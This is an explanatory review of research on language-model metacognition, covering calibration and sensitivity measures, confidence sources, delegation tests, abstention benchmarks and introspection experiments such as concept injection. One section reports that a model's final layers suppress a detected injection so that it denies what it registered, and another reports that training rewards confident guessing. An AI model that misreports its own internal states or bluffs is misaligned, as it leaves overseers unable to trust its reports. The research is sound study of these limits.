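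*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show how a model can do well on calibration but poorly on sensitivity, or the reverse. In a similar example, models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Model B gives 95% confidence to 60 answers, all of them right, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 10 are right.

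| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 70 |
| Average confidence | 70% | 81% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Errors found by rechecking 40 answers | 12 on average | 30 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, while B is overconfident by 11 points on average. Pairing each of B's 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,800 pairs and ties in the other 300. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (1,800 + 150) / 2,100, or about 0.93. Someone with time to recheck 40 answers could find all 30 of B's errors by choosing its 40 lowest-confidence answers. With A, they would have to choose at random and would find 12 errors on average.

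B's fault is also easier to fix. Anyone with a record of B's past results could read its 95% as 100% and its 60% as 25%. That would make B perfectly calibrated and leave its AUROC unchanged. This correction can't help A, because A gives all its answers the same confidence.

A nevertheless does better than B on expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration. It is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, which gives 0 for A and 17 percentage points for B. B does better on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), with 0.13 against A's 0.21, where lower is better. The Brier score depends on both calibration and sensitivity, so a poor score alone does not show which of the two is weak.

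### Separating monitoring from skill

AUROC depends partly on how hard the questions are. When they are very hard, many right answers are lucky guesses, which no monitor could tell from unlucky ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that metacognition can look good by accident when the questions are easy.

Psychologists try to correct for this with signal detection theory. Suppose someone has to judge whether statements are true or false. Each statement produces some internal evidence of its truth, and true statements produce more on average, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures skill at the task:

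d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true statements the person calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false ones they call true. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who says "true" to 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones has a d′ of about 2.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings, if the observer's confidence used all the evidence behind each decision. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.2, the M-ratio is 0.6, so the person's confidence ratings did not use some of the evidence that guided the decisions. A ratio above 1 suggests that confidence used information that the decisions did not, as when people notice a mistake just after they answer.

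*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using meta-d′ to test AI systems wherever possible. It also acknowledges recent evidence that the M-ratio depends more on skill, and on a general tendency towards high or low confidence, than psychologists long believed.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language models in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*. They gave models two-option questions, collected an answer and a confidence score for each, and sorted the scores into a few levels. They calculated each model's skill from its answers alone, then worked out how much skill a model with ideal monitoring would need to produce the same mix of answers and confidence levels. Their measure of metacognition was the gap between needed and actual skill. Averaged over eight datasets, the measure's coefficient of variation (spread relative to the mean)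 stayed below 0.01, compared with 0.26 to 0.73 for AUROC, expected calibration error and the Brier score.

A measure that ignores task skill should be stable, but stability could also mean that the measure hardly responds to anything. Wang, Wu and colleagues offer some evidence against that possibility. Their measure was higher for stronger models such as GPT-4, and it agreed with how well models did on a task that required them to abstain.

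### Open-ended questions

Signal detection measures of this kind need a decision between two alternatives. A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't supply one, because the model can answer with any name. In an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli treated "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives and calculated an M-ratio from them, but later withdrew those results. With this method, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is always close to 1. The small differences between models reflected the shape of the confidence distributions and depended little on how well the models monitored themselves.

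AUROC still works for open-ended questions. Cacioli also uses a measure from information theory:

information about correctness carried by confidence / total uncertainty about correctness

For model A in the example above, this is 0, because its confidence doesn't help us predict whether an answer is right. For model B it is 0.63. Before seeing B's confidence, we know only that 70% of its answers are right. Afterwards we are certain about 60 answers and still uncertain about the other 40.

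Cacioli tested four small open models on 5,000 trivia questions and used the probabilities each model gave to its answer's tokens as its confidence score.

| Model | Correct | AUROC | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 48% | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B (instruct) | 56% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B (instruct) | 58% | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B (instruct) | 63% | 0.76 | 0.15 |

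The most accurate model had the least informative confidence and the least accurate had the most informative, but the two rankings were unrelated on a second set of 3,000 questions, so the results don't establish a general trade-off between skill and monitoring. An earlier version of the paper had reported a perfect inverse relation on the trivia questions, largely because the automatic marker was biased against long answers, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Marking correct answers as wrong makes good monitoring look bad, whichever measure researchers use.

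These corrections also affect other work. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, reports several of Cacioli's M-ratio results, including one suggesting that training on human feedback harms monitoring on scientific questions. Those results seem to come from the method Cacioli has since abandoned.

### Where to find a model's confidence

Cacioli's scores came from token probabilities. A model asked for the capital of Australia might give the token "Canberra" a probability of 0.8. For longer answers, researchers can average the logarithms of the probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 get a combined score of about 0.67. These scores take little compute and are finely graded, but they depend on wording. Even when nearly all of a model's probability is on the right answer, it might be split between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

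Users can ask a chatbot how confident it is, even when the company doesn't reveal token probabilities. But the model predicts this number as it does any other text, and models produce some numbers more often than others. Cacioli cites Dai's finding that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round values. According to Liu and colleagues, Dai got more informative scores with a scale from 0 to 20.

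Another method is to ask the same question many times. If seven of ten responses agree, the confidence in that answer is 70%. Asking ten times takes ten times as much computation as asking once.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether an answer is right. They need questions with known answers to train it on.

These methods can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a small model has learned from inaccurate web pages that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It will give "Sydney" a high probability and repeat it every time, because probability and consistency both reflect how strongly the model favours an answer. Its stated confidence will probably be high too, since people seldom hedge when they name a capital. But a probe trained on geography questions might have learned that this model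 often gets the capital wrong when it isn't the country's largest city, and give the answer a low score.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, changes how a model's token probabilities compare with the confidence it states. A model trained on human ratings learns to produce responses that people prefer, so the probability it gives a token may no longer match the chance that the token is correct. Liu and colleagues list this training among the causes of overconfidence. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that Tian and colleagues favoured stated confidence over token probabilities for models trained this way.

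Training can also reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes this as part of the reason models make up facts.

Post-training does not necessarily damage the underlying signal. In Cacioli's results, the token probabilities of Llama's post-trained version were slightly less informative than the base version's on trivia, but slightly more informative on the second set of questions.

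### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to estimate, before answering a question, their chance of getting it right. The multiple-choice questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without a chain of thought. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After the researchers fine-tuned each model together with a probe, the correlation rose to 0.73 on topics held back from training. Part of the rise may come from using the probe's output instead of the model's stated confidence.

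The researchers then asked what the models had learned to predict. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with what they call output consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy, or spread, of the model's probabilities over them. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

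On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was often high when it reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing right, though on many questions its accuracy was lower than that. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

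Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The held-back arithmetic problems were very similar to the training problems, while a medical test topic such as ophthalmology could be quite unlike the topics used in training. Models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when given science or medical questions. The models seem to have learned a general rule to be confident when one option stands out, along with some facts specific to the training material about which questions they tend to get right.

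The general rule is useful because a competent model's firm answers are usually correct. It fails when the model is firmly wrong, and those are the errors users are least likely to notice. Yax and colleagues suspect that such errors cannot be detected from within the model, since a false belief and a true one can produce the same signal. They cite Caziot and Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in what they see also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy. The feeling of rightness has a similar weakness.

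### Tests without self-report

A model can learn from its training text that people sound sure about simple arithmetic and unsure about obscure treaties. Its stated confidence might then describe how hard a question looks and have little to do with its own knowledge. Researchers who study animals can't ask for a report at all, so they let the animal skip difficult trials and see which ones it skips. Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea to language models. (He is not the Ackerman who wrote *Meta-Reasoning* with Thompson.)

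In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many right answers as possible. Before the game, the model sees how well the teammate did on similar questions. Ackerman had already tested the model on all the questions, so he could check whether it passed the teammate the ones it tended to get wrong. He used 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer form.

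A model might succeed by passing on questions that look hard for anybody. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for topic, length, the kind of answer required and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still passed on more of the questions they had earlier got wrong, but the effect was weak. The partial correlation between earlier correctness and the choice to answer never exceeded 0.3. When Ackerman used the spread of a model's token probabilities instead of correctness, the best model reached nearly 0.5, so some models were using a signal of uncertainty even where it didn't predict correctness well. This measure of spread worked badly for models in thinking mode because they were nearly certain of an answer by the end of their reasoning, which left little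 variation to analyse.

Newer models generally did better, but few used their knowledge well. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted whether a model would delegate were linked to the wrong choice. Several models, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models tended to answer for themselves even when the teammate was better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate scored higher together than either would have alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

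Psychologists would call most of these failures of control. A model may have a usable estimate of its chance of being right and still answer out of habit. The test therefore probably understates how well the models monitor themselves.

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can predict its own answers. The model sees a question it answered earlier, without its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and to choose a different one. To avoid repeating itself, it has to work out which answer it would have given. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 60% when told they were wrong, the increase is 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, or half.

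The best any model achieved was about half. Ackerman checked whether some of the improvement came from choosing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini improved on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that these strategies didn't explain. These three models did not have the same advantage in the Delegate Game, so knowing whether one can answer may be a separate ability from knowing what one would answer.

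All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones did better, so the results are a poor guide to how large the effects would be today. Ackerman also can't fully rule out cues that his controls missed. Passing such tests does not by itself show that a model is reading its own internal states. Researchers have studied that question by planting concepts in a network's activations and by comparing a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's.

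### Confidence before and after a task

People often judge their performance better after a task than before it, because they have noticed where they struggled. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots do the same, using five studies that compared them with people. The first two concerned future events. When predicting American football results, for example, ChatGPT was better calibrated than 502 human participants, but neither was much good at telling which predictions would come true.

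In the other three studies, participants estimated their total score both before and after the task. They guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, answered 22 trivia questions, or answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether one sports team had better grades than another. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and actual number of right answers, first for estimates made before the task and then for those made after it.

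| | Sketches | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

On the sketches, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted about 10 right answers, averaged fewer than one, and afterwards estimated more than 14. ChatGPT also became more overconfident, while people's estimates improved. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing a task, such as how hard it was to think of an answer, and that chatbots have no such experience.

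The later studies show a less clear difference between models and people than Liu and colleagues describe. They summarise the research as showing that models struggle to adjust their confidence after a task and people do not. But both Claude models' estimates improved after the trivia questions, and Haiku's improved again on the university questions. People's estimates clearly improved only with the sketches, and after the trivia they estimated that they had done worse than chance. Gemini was the only system whose estimates got clearly worse every time. The versions tested were mostly free ones from 2024 and early 2025, so the differences between them may matter more than any general conclusion about chatbots.

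Gemini's results also show that poor calibration can occur alongside good sensitivity. Its estimate of its total score on the sketches was far off, yet its confidence in individual guesses had an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.79 for people. That figure is uncertain because Gemini got so few right, but it suggests that its correct guesses tended to come with higher confidence. The human participants showed the opposite pattern on the trivia. They predicted their total quite accurately beforehand, but their confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

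### Putting uncertainty into words

A model might have a good internal signal of uncertainty that its answers don't convey to the user. Researchers call the match between a model's expressed and internal uncertainty *faithful calibration*. Ordinary calibration compares a model's confidence with the truth, whereas faithful calibration compares its wording with how consistently it gives the same answer. Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1932 five times and gives other years the rest of the time. A flat statement that the bridge opened in 1932 would be unfaithful, even if the date was right. The same statement would be faithful if the model had answered 1932 all ten times, whether or not the date was right.

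Liu and colleagues report that leading models largely fail to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, citing Yona and colleagues and several studies of their own. Special prompts and existing calibration methods did not solve the problem. Telling the model in a prompt that it has good metacognition brought consistent improvement, as did rewarding accurate self-assessment during reinforcement learning. The prompt's success suggests that the models already had some of the information they needed but had not been expressing it.

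Wording matters because users act on it. According to Cash and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues found that people are more confident in models' answers than the models' token probabilities justify.

### Declining to answer

A model that detects its own ignorance can say "I don't know". Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Models may decline to answer its factual questions, and the company reports a "hallucination rate":

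wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

One measure of self-monitoring is the share of a model's failures to answer correctly in which it gave a wrong answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without any loss of accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a version with harder questions released that October, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

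The rate depends on a model's willingness to abstain as well as on its monitoring. Models A and B in the example both answered every question, so both have a rate of 100%, although B's confidence is far more informative. If A declined 40 questions at random, it would have 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and its rate would drop to 31% without any monitoring. If B declined the 40 questions it was less sure of, its rate would drop to zero, but it would also lose 10 right answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* makes a related objection to studies that treat fewer hallucinations as proof of better metacognition.

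The company's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, helps to separate the two. Random abstention would lower A's net score from 40 to 24, while selective abstention would raise B's from 40 to 60. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October version, 68%, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have got about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

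About 93% of Carbon's full answers were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would also have got about 93% right by answering them all, but no model came close to that score. Carbon's low rate of wrong answers must therefore come partly from recognising which questions it was likely to get wrong.

Calibration also affects the net score. A model gains points on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. When Model B reports 60% confidence, it is right only 25% of the time, so if it relied on that figure, it would answer those 40 questions and lose points. Its poor calibration would cause this loss even though its sensitivity is good enough to pick out the doubtful answers.

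## Introspection: whether self-monitoring reads the model's own states

A model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones even if that confidence only reflects how hard the questions look. Anyone who has marked a few hundred of the model's answers could also predict many of its mistakes from the questions, without seeing its internal workings.

Introspection is knowledge of one's own states that comes from those states and not from cues an outsider could use. People often think they are introspecting when they aren't. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite psychological research in which people made up explanations for their own behaviour and judged their memories by shallow cues such as familiarity. Whether AI models can introspect matters in practice because, as Liu and colleagues point out, researchers could ask an introspective model about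 its beliefs and goals instead of analysing its internals.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

One test of introspection is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can from the same evidence. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that the first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had information its behaviour didn't reveal. However, the team's paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, reports that models struggled to predict their behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and that the training didn't help them with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

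The second model might have done worse just because the two models differed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises this objection and controls for how similar two models are. The researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, then compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

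Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, ran a similar comparison using temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. High temperatures tend to produce strange sentences, so a model that has just written one can guess that its temperature was high, but so can anyone else who reads the sentence. The researchers compared models' judgements of their own temperature with judgements by other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. They found that models can appear to introspect under a loose definition but fail a stricter one.

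Under Song and colleagues' stricter definition, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the model could run it thousands of times and learn a great deal about it.

### Two conditions

Singh and colleagues think that a model must do more than outperform an outsider to count as introspecting. Its report must depend on internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone, which they call *privileged access*. The report must also come from *second-order computation*, meaning a representation about another representation, such as "I produced that answer by guessing".

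They give an example that has privileged access without second-order computation. A model's internal state is a vector, and a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the vector's length exceeds a threshold. Take a state with only two numbers and a threshold of 10:

length of (3, 4) = √(3² + 4²) = 5

If someone adds (6, 8), the state becomes (9, 12), its length rises to 15, and the rule prints its message. The report is true, and an outsider who saw only the input could not have produced it. But the rule only compares a number with a threshold, and it contains no representation of what the state is or what it normally looks like.

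Singh and colleagues compare the difference to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. All of a language model's computation uses its internal states. Even a model that labels a film review as positive is reading its own state, but nobody takes this as evidence of introspection.

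Binder's result may have the same limitation. A model could predict its behaviour by simulating what it would do in the situation. This would give it an advantage over outsiders without requiring thoughts about its own thoughts. Singh and colleagues report that Binder's team recognised this possibility.

Second-order computation is a demanding requirement that some accounts of human self-knowledge don't include. On one account, people infer their own mental states the same way they infer other people's. On another, someone answers "Do I believe it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain. Singh and colleagues accept that models could more easily meet these weaker standards, but challenge the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their internal states.

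### Concept injection

A model's report of its internal state is hard to check when nobody knows what that state is. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, approached this problem by planting a known state in the model, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Lindsey calls the technique concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

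The experimenter first finds a pattern for a concept such as bread. The model receives the prompt "Tell me about bread", and the experimenter records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for similar prompts about other words leaves a vector for what is distinctive about bread:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The experimenter then tells the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Meanwhile, at one layer, the experimenter adds the vector to the model's activations:

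h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the injection. The injection starts just before the question and continues throughout the reply. In a control trial, the experimenter asks the same question but adds nothing.

Lindsey counted a reply as successful only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before using the word for the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already started writing about the injected concept can infer from its own text that something is wrong. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies.

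Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, on 50 randomly chosen words. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was made at the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, with a strength of 2. In 100 control trials, none of the production models reported an injection. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

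Weak injections often went undetected, and strong ones dominated the reply or garbled it. Sometimes the injected concept influenced the wording of a denial. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Yes answers did not increase. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed a detection because this let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. A variant of the prompt told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread either way. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

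Lindsey also tested base models, which have had no post-training, and none reported injections more often than it raised false alarms. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to expect this result, since a model trained to predict text written by others gains no obvious advantage from inspecting itself. One reader replied that the internet is full of people describing their thoughts, but agreed that learning to imitate them is training in acting. If models do introspect, post-training probably helps bring out the ability.

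Lindsey calls the ability "functional introspective awareness" and stresses that models usually fail to show it. The test verifies that the model detected an injection and named the concept, but doesn't verify details the model adds, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". Lindsey's definition of introspection also requires something much like second-order computation, for which he acknowledges having only indirect evidence. None of these tests establishes whether the models are conscious.

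### A model that denies what it has detected

Lindsey's injection continued during the reply, so it could have affected the words directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out using an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the prewritten first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The model stores the results of earlier processing for later use, so traces of the concept remained in its memory but not in the text.

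When the researchers asked the model whether there had been an injection, without giving it background information, it almost always said no. An injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they first gave it a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The researchers also used a logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token scores as if it were the model's final output. It showed that the network had registered the injection but that its last layers suppressed the answer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three.

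In a further test, the model had to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. At layer 62, with the most favourable prompt, it gave the correct concept a probability of 99.9% for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but it never identified "cats" or "bread". A general tendency to say yes would not easily explain these results. Researchers who test models only by asking them could therefore miss some of what the models detect. Ferrara (2026), in *OWMI*, found a related split in a model's self-report, where the confidence score carried a signal that the answer did not.

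Other results suggest that the detection was crude. The injection hardly affected questions with obvious answers, but it shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. In some conditions, this shift was larger than the one on the introspection question. The model was 70% accurate when the researchers correctly described an injection into its activations, but 84% accurate when they gave it the same document and falsely said they had fine-tuned its weights. With Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report an intervention that outsiders couldn't detect without special access, not that it has second-order representations.

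### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, people watch a live display of their own brain activity and learn to influence it. Ji-An Li and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, in experiments that Singh and colleagues describe and re-examine. A Llama model read short first-person sentences, some of which described wrongdoing, while the researchers recorded its activations. They then chose a direction in the space of possible activations and measured how far each sentence's activations pointed that way:

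score = h · w

where h is the vector for the sentence and w is the chosen direction. They sorted the scores into two groups, showed the model a series of sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label a new sentence. In a second task, they told the model to push its score towards one group. The models had some success at both tasks, and Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control their own activations.

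Singh and colleagues took some directions from a probe trained to detect wrongdoing. The model could get the labels for such a direction right from whether a sentence described bad behaviour, without monitoring its own activations. They therefore shuffled the wrongdoing labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was still a real feature of the model's activations, but it no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the sentences. Accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label. The models may have some access to their activations, but they could not use it to report on an arbitrary direction.

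The other directions were principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. For these, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The control task has a similar problem, since a model can move its score toward wrongdoing by writing about wrongdoing.

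Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, models had to report how strongly they held a remembered fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by claiming that the capital of France was Rome rather than Paris. Classifiers given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the correct category 50 to 57% of the time, compared with 42 to 54% for the models.

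These reanalyses show that the models could have used shortcuts, but not that they did. However, demonstrating privileged access requires a task whose answer can't be inferred from the input, and in these experiments it largely could be. They therefore provide little evidence of introspection.

### Strange states and strange inputs

This objection doesn't apply to concept injection, because the text is the same whether or not the experimenter injects anything. Singh and colleagues accept that the method tests privileged access, but they question what the models detect. A model might detect that its activations have changed, or only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, both were true on exactly the same trials, so the results can't show which one the models detected.

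Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding "gaslight" trials, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it, but left its activations unchanged. When given only Lindsey's two options, injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey had found in Claude, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. A model told that it is obsessed with bread might reasonably choose "injected thought" when the only alternative is that nothing happened, so this is not a clear failure.

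The version that adds a third option, manipulation of the text, is stronger evidence. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and tended to choose injection even when the manipulation was in the text. Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's results with two options, also failed with three. Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that these models can introspect. A system could represent the content of its own states without knowing what caused them, and training could probably teach models to tell the two manipulations apart.

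*Introspection or entropy* proposes a simpler explanation, based on tests of 14 open models. The tests measured D, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", before it converts scores into probabilities. If these are the only two answers, then

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^−D)

A shift in D can leave a model's answers almost unchanged. If D rises from −10 to −6, the probability of "yes" goes from about 0.005% to 0.25%, so the answer is still almost always no. The same rise from −2 to 2 takes the probability from 12% to 88%. Lindsey's control counted yes answers to questions with clear answers, so it could have missed a general push towards "yes".

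The tests found such a push. On average across the 14 models, injection raised D about as much for questions like "Is the Earth flat?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Individual models varied widely. D moved much more on the introspection question in Qwen-1.7B, and much more on the factual questions in Qwen-32B. When the correct answer was yes, as with "Is the Earth round?", injection tended to lower D. Injection therefore seemed to make models less sure of the answer they would otherwise have given. The study partly follows *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), which attributed yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B to a general shift towards "yes".

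In a further test, the models were asked whether they had detected a particular concept. In every model, injecting that concept raised D no more than injecting an unrelated one. Singh and colleagues cite other critics who argue that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify it. When a model does name the concept, the injection itself may be making that word more likely.

### Replications and replies

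Other researchers have had mixed results repeating Lindsey's experiment. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that no response met Lindsey's criteria at any layer or strength tested. Above a certain strength, the model reliably named the concept, but the rest of the text was nonsense.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), which Eleos AI Research published in December, is the broadest review so far. Derek Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The review also examines how models' accurate reports relate to their tendency to deny having mental states. A model trained to say it has no thoughts might deny an injection that it had detected, so a failure to report an injection doesn't prove that the model didn't detect it. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other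 factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Shiller thinks this generally undermines the case for introspection, although definitive conclusions aren't yet possible.

In the discussion of *Introspection or entropy*, one of the Qwen researchers objected that its experiments left the injection running while the models answered. The Qwen team had switched off their injection by then, so it could not have directly raised the probability of the concept's name. The researcher also pointed to the model's ability to pick out the right concept, which neither uncertainty nor a bias towards "yes" would explain. This defends the Qwen result well but helps Lindsey's less, because Lindsey's injections continued during the reply.

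In one experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into Claude models over the words of a sentence they were reading. The models could often name the concept when asked about their thoughts, and could also copy out the sentence correctly, so the injection had not simply made them think the word was in the text. This result counts against the idea that Claude models generally confuse their inputs with their internal states. It doesn't contradict the results with gaslight trials, which came from other models and a different task.

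In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The text was identical both times, so the model must have drawn on its earlier states. Still, a simple check of whether the word matched those states might be enough to produce this result, and Lindsey notes that the results are compatible with many mechanisms.

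Models usually run without injected concepts, so it also matters whether they can detect their ordinary states. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, Pearson-Vogel's team argues that a model that can detect injected concepts can presumably also access the activations that arise naturally. But the length rule described earlier could detect a large injection without revealing anything about a normal state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some support for the team's view, because it found that the parts of a model that detect anomalies also help it report its own signals. The study leaves open whether models have privileged access without special training.

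### What would settle the question

A convincing experiment would first have to rule out clues in the input. In one study that Singh and colleagues discuss, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights. A model choosing flats, for example, might learn to count noise three times as heavily as rent. The models could then report their weights accurately, even though the question didn't reveal them. However, they might have been recalling facts about themselves stored during training rather than monitoring their decisions as they made them.

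Researchers would also need a case in which second-order monitoring and a simpler mechanism predict different reports. Singh and colleagues think even this would not be enough without evidence from inside the network of a monitoring process that researchers can separate from the process it monitors.

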